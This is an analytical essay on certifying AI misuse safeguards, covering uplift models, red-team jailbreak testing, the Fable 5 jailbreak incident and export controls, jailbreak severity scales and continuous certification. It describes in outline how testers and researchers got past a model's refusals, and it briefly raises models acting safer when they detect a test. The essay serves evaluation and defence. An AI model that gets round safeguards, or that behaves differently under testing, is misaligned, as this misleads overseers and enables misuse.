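Account bans are tested separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, instead of actually banning them, and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the red team can't use. If opening a new account takes ten hours and a tester would have lost five accounts, the curve shifts by 50 hours.

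The developer combines the adjusted curves into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. E(r) is a distribution because some testers are much faster than others.

The last step is the uplift model, which compares the risk with the AI system to the risk without it. In each case the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The time-cost curve p(t) gives the chance that someone who invests time t will succeed. The willingness-to-pay curve f(t) describes how much time people are prepared to invest. The model's uplift is R with the protected system minus R with no AI system. (The published formula for the second case contains the curve for the unprotected model, evidently by mistake, since the uplift could then never be positive.)

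Safeguards enter through the time-cost curve. If an unprotected model lets a novice make Q requests an hour, r requests take r/Q hours. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) hours, so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

### A worked example

Suppose 100 novices a year begin an attempt that requires 50 answers from a chatbot. With an unprotected model, each can use one answer per eight-hour day, so the project takes 400 hours. Without AI, it takes 1,000 hours. Testers needed 150 hours to get all 50 answers past the safeguards, and bans add another 50 hours, so the project takes 600 hours with the protected model. Threat experts estimate how many of the 100 novices would persist that long.

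| | Hours needed | People who finish | More than without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 400 | 40 | 30 |
| Protected model | 600 | 22 | 12 |

The safeguards add 200 hours and prevent 18 of the 30 extra completed attempts. If 1% of people who finish the project cause a disaster, the model's uplift falls from 0.30 disasters a year to 0.12. A developer with a threshold of 0.20 could release the model only with the safeguards.

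The average of 200 hours hides variation between novices that the separate curves would show. Suppose half of the novices get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need 400 hours, which still averages 200. The fast half then finish in 400 hours, which 40% of people would tolerate, and the slow half in 800, which perhaps 14% would. As a result, 27 people finish instead of 22, and the number of extra people who finish rises from 12 to 17. A developer who used only the average would underestimate the uplift by almost a third.

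The formula can also overstate the benefit of safeguards. If they added 700 hours, the project would take 1,100 hours with the chatbot, and fewer than ten people would finish. The estimated uplift would then be negative, implying that the chatbot reduces crime. In reality a novice would give up on the chatbot and spend 1,000 hours without it, so the developer should set any negative estimate to zero.

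### The claim tree

Clymer and colleagues arrange all this as a tree in which the lower claims support the ones above them. In simplified form:

- The AI system does not raise the risk of a class of harm above a threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one known route.
  - With the safeguards and procedures in place, its help along that route stays below the threshold.
    - The developer corrects the system within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
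    - The tests and the uplift model give an upper limit on the risk a month ahead.
    - That limit is below the threshold today.
  - The safeguards stay in place for as long as the system is in use.

The tree is most useful for showing where the evidence is thin. The red team's results support only part of one branch, the upper limit on risk. For several other claims, including that novices have no other dangerous route and that the uplift model is conservative, the tree lists "expert assessment" as the evidence. An assessor who spent the whole budget on more attack hours would strengthen only the part of the argument that is already best supported.

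One supporting claim is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it refused more often when it detected a test, every curve would overstate how well the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Their argument was about the models of the time, so an assessor would need new evidence for each new model.

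### Whether testers are better than the attackers they represent

The safety case requires testers who are, on average, more competent than individual novices. This is easy to believe of people the developer hires for their record of breaking safeguards. Clymer and colleagues add sensible precautions. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. All testers may use whatever a novice could find or buy, including other AI models and black-market jailbreaks.

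Even if testers are better than attackers on average, they can miss a jailbreak that an attacker finds, because there are far more attackers. Suppose each of 20 testers has a one-in-20 chance of finding a certain jailbreak, and each of 1,000 novices has a one-in-500 chance. The testers will find it about 64% of the time, and at least one novice will find it about 86% of the time. The total risk hardly changes if that novice keeps it secret, but everyone else's evasion time falls sharply if the novice posts it online. This is why Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue throughout deployment, possibly as a bug bounty.

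An assessor could check the premise by giving novices the same task and comparing their curves with the professionals'. If several novices did better than the typical professional, the tests would not provide the cautious estimate that the safety case needs.

### Whether the requests are representative

The choice of requests can make a system look stronger or weaker than it is. AISI found that attack times for one model can differ widely between topics, so a set that left out an easy topic would make the whole system look strong. Clymer and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative for areas with many routes to harm, such as hacking, in which the developer picks requests that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get answers even to those, they probably can't get answers to harder ones either.

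FAR.AI's work shows how hard it is to write a good set of requests. For the technical half, Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken open model draft the requests, and two outside experts then rated each one. The experts largely agreed about biology and cyberattacks but disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, because many procedures in those fields also have industrial or educational uses. The researchers also avoided the most extreme requests because safeguards may recognise those more easily. The resulting set is good for comparing safeguards, but it was not designed to match the sequence of questions in a real weapons project, which the uplift model needs.

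The number of requests a harmful project needs also matters. The uplift model measures progress by how many answers someone has collected, which is reasonable for a project that needs 50 answers over several months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. If someone needs only one answer, they have it as soon as one attack works, and the rest of the curve is irrelevant.

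To check whether the first set represents the threat, the assessor could ask a second group of experts to write their own set without seeing it. If testers' curves on the two sets differed widely, the assessor could not trust either set to be representative.

### Whether anyone can estimate willingness to pay

The weakest premise is the willingness-to-pay curve, because threat experts supply it from their own judgement and there are few cases to check it against, at least for biological weapons. In the worked example, the experts thought 22 of 100 people would persist for 600 hours. If a second group agreed with them about 400 and 1,000 hours but thought 36 people would persist for 600, the same red-team evidence would give an uplift of 0.26 disasters a year instead of 0.12, and the model would fail the threshold of 0.20.

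The estimates for the time-cost curves are not much firmer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools like web search. Without one, the 1,000 hours in the example would be a guess. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached the top of the public biology benchmarks, that the implications for real risk were unclear, and that developers often reveal little about their other tests.

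It also matters what the baseline contains. Clymer and colleagues compare the protected system with a world in which it does not exist. Other AI systems would still be available in that world, and Timm and colleagues warn that someone whom one model refuses could look for another. If a rival's chatbot is easy to jailbreak, a developer can argue that its own chatbot adds no risk, since criminals would use the rival's anyway. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each make this argument about the other, and both would pass. A certification scheme should therefore set one baseline for all developers, preferably a world with no AI help.

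### GovAI's graded safeguard levels

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a less numerical approach in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper makes seven recommendations and sketches how an assessor could combine several kinds of result into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain threat actors.

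Developers would report their results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards wrongly block harmless requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one such benchmark, which measures both refusals of dangerous biology questions and answers to safe ones. Developers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass.

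GovAI wants a separate report for each major deployment, because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. This is clearly better than a single result per model. Suppose experts need 40 hours to jailbreak the model on the public website, but only two hours on a version for business customers with looser filters. A certificate that listed "40 hours" without naming the website would overstate the protection against anyone who could open a business account. For a programme that gives vetted scientists fewer restrictions, jailbreak tests matter less, and the assessor needs to know how easily an impostor could get in. Clymer and colleagues' separate test of identity checks would provide that evidence.

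The proposal also calls for safeguard requirements that rise as a model becomes more helpful to someone making a biological weapon, even between the thresholds at which developers now change their rules. In the worked example, the unprotected model saves a novice 600 hours, so safeguards have to add about 600 to cancel the benefit. If the next version cuts the project to 200 hours, saving 800, safeguards have to add 800. Safeguards that stayed the same strength would leave more uplift than before.

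Levels are more practical than Clymer and colleagues' estimate, because an assessor can place a system in a broad band without estimating how many disasters it would cause. But if the assessor adds up scores, as the Common Criteria do for attack potential, a high score for monitoring can offset a low score for filters that anyone can bypass. The total would be misleading unless the monitoring caught the people who got past the filters. GovAI describes its framework as preliminary, and says that current evaluations concentrate on the model and mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

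### The case against a single risk number

Some developers' rules already refer to expected harm but don't quantify it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which is "additional expected harm at severe scale". They try to quantify such thresholds by multiplying, for each type of attack, the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the same product for a world without AI.

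For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. For cyberattacks, they estimated that public access to the most capable models would add about $68 billion of damage a year. That figure depends on an estimate that existing cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers made their own assumptions about attack volumes, success rates and the effects of different kinds of access.

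Errors of this kind multiply. If five independent inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 12. A developer that wants to pass also has a lot of room to choose favourable inputs, and nobody could easily prove the resulting estimate wrong afterwards. If a certificate puts the risk at 0.01 disasters a year and the true figure is 0.1, there is still a 90% chance that the first year will pass without a disaster.

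A total can also hide which kinds of harm it includes. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and off-the-shelf malware. A developer could reduce the total considerably by blocking phishing emails while doing nothing about attacks on power grids.

Defenders of risk estimates can fairly reply that someone has to decide whether to release the model, and that this decision involves a judgement about harm whether or not anyone writes it down. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Building one forces people to state their assumptions and shows which of them affect the estimate.

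Some conclusions also hold despite the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate with $1 billion, the damage that California's AI safety law treats as catastrophic, although the law refers to a single incident and their estimate covers a year. Even with the lowest figure in the range for existing cybercrime, and their other assumptions unchanged, public access would add about $14 billion in damage, far above the benchmark. Their calculation also gives testers a target. To bring the added damage below $1 billion, access restrictions and other safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. They don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this, and they say that such estimates should inform release decisions without determining them.

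The objections are strong enough that certificates should not state a single risk number for now, particularly for biological weapons. The published evidence would not support one anyway. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on developers' safety reports, concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, but not a full, valid safety case.

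The uplift model can still help set the standard for a certificate. A regulator could use it to decide how many hours the safeguards must add for an AI model of a given ability, with a margin for disagreement among the experts. The assessor would then certify only the number of hours added. In the worked example, the two groups of experts disagreed about whether 200 added hours were enough, but they had no reason to dispute the figure itself, because testers had measured it and others could measure it again.

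## When an attack succeeds: severity and the Fable 5 case

A certificate can remain valid after a successful attack if it states how many hours an attack takes, but not if it states that no attack exists. The latter statement was almost certainly false when the assessor signed it. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt (summarised in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*). The proof doesn't cover how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so it doesn't contradict claims about the effort an attack takes.

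That same month, a successful attack led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although Anthropic had never claimed that the model was unbreakable. The company and the US government disagreed about how serious the attack was and had no agreed way to measure its severity.

### What one success refutes

The damage to a certificate depends partly on how much the attack unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates three kinds of jailbreak. The company sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests.

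| Kind of jailbreak | What it unlocks | Strongest claim it refutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Probably harmless tasks that the filters block as a precaution | "Nobody can get past the filters" |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | "Nobody can get this particular kind of harmful help" |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviour | "No universal jailbreak exists" |

Whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere is separate from how broadly a jailbreak works. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give criminals nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, while a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model could reveal an unknown flaw in software that every bank uses. A universal jailbreak therefore doesn't necessarily disprove a claim about expected harm, and a narrow one could be enough to disprove it.

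For an effort claim, the assessor also has to know how many people tried and failed, a number that news of a jailbreak rarely includes. Suppose the certified claim is that fewer than one in ten skilled attackers will succeed within 40 hours, and somebody succeeds. If 200 such attackers had each tried for 40 hours and only one had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be below 2.4%, and the claim would be better supported than before. If only two had tried, the success would be worrying but weak evidence against the claim, because a true rate of 10% would produce at least one success in two attempts 19% of the time.

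### From launch to export controls in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. Testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch, and FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it found none afterwards.

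An administration official told Axios that the administration had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

Within days, officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

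On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

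### Comparison tests and a new filter

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

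These tests are good evidence that the help in the report was available elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could have unlocked. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's paper, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. If those tasks were easy enough for Haiku 4.5, the results could not have shown whether the technique also worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. An assessor could test this by trying the technique on Fable 5 with 30 tasks that Mythos 5 completes and weaker models don't. If it failed on all 30, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for such tasks would be about 10%.

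Anthropic also reported only whether the other models could do the tasks. Comparing success rates would have been more informative. Suppose Fable 5 finds a vulnerability in 90 of 100 attempts and a weaker model finds it in one. An attacker with the weaker model needs 90 times as many attempts on average, and has to sort through far more wrong answers.

Although Anthropic considered the technique almost harmless, it trained a new filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only the reported technique, not variations on it. An attacker can also keep repeating a request that occasionally gets through.

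The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the filter probably did little to reduce the help attackers can get, while making Fable 5 less useful to programmers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

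### What each side said and what outsiders could check

According to CNAS, the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could break the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the demonstration of an exploit seemed to be what alarmed the White House (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Such demonstrations can show attackers how to break into a system, but security teams also use them to work out what to protect.

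Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Stamos also led a group of security professionals who published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* on 14 June. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and the total later passed 100, according to SC Media. The signatories argued that any good coding model must judge whether code is insecure, and that several other models could do what had alarmed the government. They asked for rules based on scientific evaluation that give developers time to fix problems.

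Moussouris signed the letter and went further in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 had refused the researchers' initial request to look for security problems. It then answered requests that she considers ordinary defensive work, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing repairs. She denied that this was a bypass and said that any attempt to prevent it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's new filter partly supports her view, because it blocked the technique but also interfered with harmless coding. In July Moussouris was still complaining that the safeguards got in defenders' way.

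Outsiders could check very little of this in June.

| Evidence | What was public |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's paper | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris, but not the paper |
| The Commerce Department's letter | Parts quoted or described by journalists and lawyers |
| Tests on weaker models | The names of the models and the overall result |
| Tests of the new filter | "Over 99%", without the number of attempts |
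| The government's own assessment | No technical findings |

The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. Amazon said it does not share details of its security discussions with governments. Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had given it to her. Most of the other signatories were relying on their experience with similar models, which is relevant but doesn't show what Amazon found. The many signatures are therefore much weaker independent confirmation than they seem.

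Anthropic's account is still the better supported, because it named models that other people could test and the government produced no technical evidence against it. The end of the controls doesn't settle whether the danger was real. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. That wording is equally consistent with the new filter having removed a real danger and with there never having been one. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, officials may have acted before they heard from their own experts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there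 had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What a certificate would have lost

If an assessor had certified Fable 5 on launch day, a statement that certain tests had taken place would have been true on both 9 June and 12 June. A claim that the model resisted a list of known attacks would have been disproved only if the list included Amazon's technique. A claim that skilled attackers need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak would also have held, because nobody had found one.

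The attack would have cast more doubt on an effort claim about narrower help. If the certificate had said that getting any blocked security task done takes 40 hours, a success within three days of launch would have been a reason to reopen it. The timing alone wouldn't have disproved the claim, because three days is 72 hours and Amazon hasn't published how many researchers worked on the attack or for how long.

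The expected-harm claim depends on the comparison with other models. If criminals could already get the same help from GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak, the estimate of expected harm should hardly change. The government's response would have suited a certificate that promised no jailbreaks of any kind, and Anthropic was right that no developer could meet that standard. Narrowness alone is a poor defence, since one narrow jailbreak can unlock something very dangerous, so Anthropic's better argument was that this jailbreak unlocked nothing new.

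### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to develop it. The model is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with which the security industry rates ordinary software flaws. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

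- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and work it takes to turn a known technique into a running attack.
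- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work scores 0.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one, and a disagreement over a single level would change the assessed severity fourfold.

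If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, graders may raise the level calculated from the sum if they think it understates the danger, for instance because nobody can block the technique soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner detects the flaw, and the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model's behavior is identical. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, which limits the grader's discretion on a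 given date but allows a fresh calculation when newer tools exist.

By the same logic, Amazon's find would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison tests were sound.

### Grading a hypothetical find

Suppose a researcher spends three months developing a jailbreak that gets a model to find one critical, previously unknown flaw in software that runs on most of the world's web servers. She reports it privately to the developer.

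| Axis | Facts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Expert-level result that no other tool can produce | 4 |
| Breadth | Works for this one vulnerability | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Low |
| Discoverability | Three months of specialist work, kept confidential | 0 |

Three of the scores are at or near the bottom, so the sum is low for something that could disrupt much of the internet. Anthropic's draft lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. The most important rating here therefore comes from the grader's judgement rather than the sum.

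If the researcher later posts her method online, its discoverability score rises to the maximum. If other people find that it works on more kinds of software, its breadth score also rises. Once ordinary scanners detect the original flaw, a jailbreak useful only for finding that flaw falls to CJS-0. An assessor can learn very little from a "CJS-2" in a report without the date of the grading and the list of tools used for comparison.

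### Problems with a moving baseline

A baseline that moves with the available tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since blocking help that everyone already has does little good. But graders have to decide which tools count. Anthropic's draft includes scanners, public hacking tools and comparable AI systems already deployed. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tried 1,849 prompts for harmful hacking help. The leading open-weight model broke the rules in 44% of its answers, compared with under 1% for the two best closed models. An answer that breaks the rules isn't necessarily expert help, so these figures don't establish the baseline, but they suggest that many harmful requests already get an answer from some available model.

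It is less clear whether a rival's model counts as an existing tool if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If a jailbroken Grok counts, a jailbreak of another developer's model can't score above zero for anything Grok can do. If it doesn't count, the scale will overstate what some jailbreaks add to attackers' abilities. Graders could reasonably give two scores, one for each assumption.

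The scale that 0DIN, the bug-bounty program, had already published in *Quantifying the Unruly* doesn't make this allowance. It gives a jailbreak a higher score when it works on more companies' models. A technique that worked on every leading chatbot would score high on that scale, but on Anthropic's, its success on the others could count as proof that jailbreaking any one of them added nothing. 0DIN's scale is more useful for deciding how many developers to warn, and Anthropic's for estimating the extra danger from one model.

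A low score can also be misleading about the safeguard itself. CJS-0 should not count as a null result, because an assessor who certifies filters wants to know that a technique got past them. Even if the answers were harmless this time, the same technique may work on something worse.

### Who grades the find

Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in its minor category. That is debatable, because its own published list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block, and in one of Amazon's cases the model produced code that demonstrated an exploit. Moussouris describes the resulting scripts as tests of repairs, but a stricter grader might have called the same code a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic answers that weaker models could write it too, which is a good reason for a low capability score but doesn't show that the filter worked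 as intended.

A developer that grades its own failures has the same conflict of interest as one that judges submissions to its own bounty. The rule that graders may only raise a level offers some protection, but it applies after the four scores are set, and a developer that wants CJS-0 only has to score capability gain as zero.

Resilient Cyber's article similarly objects that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility, though it calls the four axes a reasonable start. Its author would prefer to merge the scale with a scoring system from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and discloses that he is a founding member of that scoring project. He also notes that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped setting repair deadlines by CVSS score, because the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Jailbreak scores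 will have the same weakness, since the same technique can do far more harm when used on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service bot. Microsoft also says that severity should depend on a jailbreak's consequences, according to Kumari, in *Explained*.

CNAS proposes that the government grade jailbreaks, with CAISI and the National Security Agency taking in reports, reproducing each attack, trying it on other companies' models and then rating it. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that work through a long task in which the model acts on its own. That distinction would have been useful for Fable 5, because the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to tasks with several steps. Government graders have no product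 to protect, but the Commerce Department acted on Amazon's report without showing its reasoning, so an official grade would also need to be published with the reasons for it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues for reporting channels outside the developers, which would at least ensure that a company was not the only one to know about the jailbreaks it had graded.

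For now, the industry is still doing this work itself. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and its baseline also moves.

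In one change, the forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. This should narrow a misleading gap that results from simply adding the scores. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help would score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10, while a secret one that gives expert help with a single target could score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3.

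The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. No government is publicly known to have used either scale to decide a case. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5, he cited his department's evaluation of the risk of diversion and gave no severity grade.

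## Keeping a certificate valid as attacks and systems change

The severity of a jailbreak and the evidence behind a certificate both depend on the tools available at the time of assessment. Suppose 30 testers fail to jailbreak a chatbot in November. By spring, the developer may have replaced the model, someone may have published a new technique, and attackers may have better software. The test results would still be accurate for November, but to vouch for the chatbot in spring, the assessor has to keep testing it and decide in advance which results would suspend the certificate.

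### Why adversarial evidence ages

AI systems change much faster than most certified products. Holders of EUCC security certificates promise that what they sell is identical to what the laboratory tested, a promise a chatbot developer could rarely keep for long. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and filters every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks, so the version that testers attack is replaced within a day. Such updates usually make a system harder to break, but developers also loosen filters that block too many harmless requests, as Anthropic did after its 2025 bounty.

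Attack techniques spread even if the system stays the same, and the people who share them may intend no harm. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a person could find the parts of some working jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a simple search.

Attackers' tools also improve. Suppose better tools halve the time an attack takes every h months. If testers needed H hours at the start and the certificate promises at least C hours, the promise holds for

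V = h × log₂(H/C) months

If testers needed 160 hours, the certified minimum is 40 hours and the halving time h is six months, V is 12 months. If h is three months, V is only six. If testers needed exactly 40 hours, the certificate has no margin and starts to become inaccurate on its first day. An assessor could estimate h by attacking an archived copy of the system every few months. The formula covers only gradual improvement in attacks and doesn't account for a published jailbreak, which can cut the time to minutes overnight.

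Attacks may succeed more often on a new version of a system because the system is weaker or because the attacker is stronger. Franco's comparison of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 left both explanations open, because he used a newer attacking model on the later version. Trying the old and new attacks on both versions would help separate the two. If the old attack succeeds on 2% of requests for each version and the new one on 8% for each, the attacks have improved and the safeguards have not changed.

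### Reading a fall in bounty reports

A bounty that runs all year gives the assessor a monthly count of reports, but a falling count does not necessarily mean that security has improved. Suppose a program receives 12 valid reports in January and four in June. The system may have fewer flaws, though there are at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
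| Fewer flaws | Skilled testers work as many hours as before and still find most planted flaws |
| Bored testers | Hours fall, especially among people with earlier finds, and a raise does little to bring them back |
| Lower relative pay | Skilled testers move to better-paid programs and return after a raise |
| Hoarding | Logs show testers using a technique weeks before they report it |

Testing hours are the most useful number to add to a count of reports. If a program received 12 reports from 2,000 hours of testing in January and four from 500 hours in June, the rate rose from six to eight reports per 1,000 hours. This suggests that flaws did not become harder to find, but four reports are too few to be sure, since the 95% interval for the June rate runs from about two to 20 per 1,000 hours.

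Planted flaws can show whether the testers' ability to find flaws has changed. If they found eight of ten in January and three of ten in June, their detection rate for such flaws fell from about 80% to 30%. Dividing the number of real flaws reported in each month by that month's rate suggests that about 15 were within reach in January and 13 in June, nearly the same number. This assumes that real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, and ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate.

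Hunting for jailbreaks can become less attractive even when the reward stays the same, as happened when OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November 2026. An assessor should therefore also record what competing programs pay. Temporarily raising the jailbreak reward is a good way to test whether it is too low. If testers put in more hours and new reports follow over several weeks, it probably was. If ten reports arrive on the first day, for jailbreaks that usually take 27 hours to find, testers had probably found them before the raise.

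Accepted reports can also decline because the developer has narrowed the bounty's scope or begun judging reports more strictly, so the assessor needs the number of rejected reports as well. If testers' hours stay steady while a growing share of their reports duplicate known jailbreaks, they may be running out of flaws they know how to find.

Black-market jailbreak prices provide a check separate from bounty reports. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. If bounty reports are falling while black-market jailbreaks get cheaper, the system has probably not become more secure.

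### A procedure for continuous certification

Under continuous certification, a certificate would stay valid only while the developer and assessor kept to an agreed schedule of tests and repairs. The hypothetical claim from earlier was that fewer than one in ten skilled attackers would find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. To support it with 95% confidence, the assessor needs at least 29 testers who each try for 40 hours and fail.

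A rolling minimum would require a set number of recent testers at all times. After a major change to the system, the count would restart at zero.

| Testers since the last major change, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the share of attackers who would succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |

If the assessor hires ten testers a month and the developer replaces the model every two months, no more than 20 people test each model. The assessor would have to hire 29 at once after each replacement. Earlier results can still count when a change could only have made the system stricter, such as an extra filter in front of an unchanged model. But they should expire after a few months, because attack tools improve. At $100 an hour, a round with 30 testers costs $120,000, so quarterly rounds would cost $480,000 a year before prizes. A leading developer can afford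 that, but a small company probably can't.

Some changes should trigger a retest before the next scheduled round. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents, suggested a list of such changes in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The list, in its *Response to Consultation*, includes a new model, new safety settings, different tools or permissions, a serious incident and a change in the threat environment. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if the rest can be shown to be unaffected. For jailbreaks this is hard to show, because a new model may respond differently to attacks that the old filters let through.

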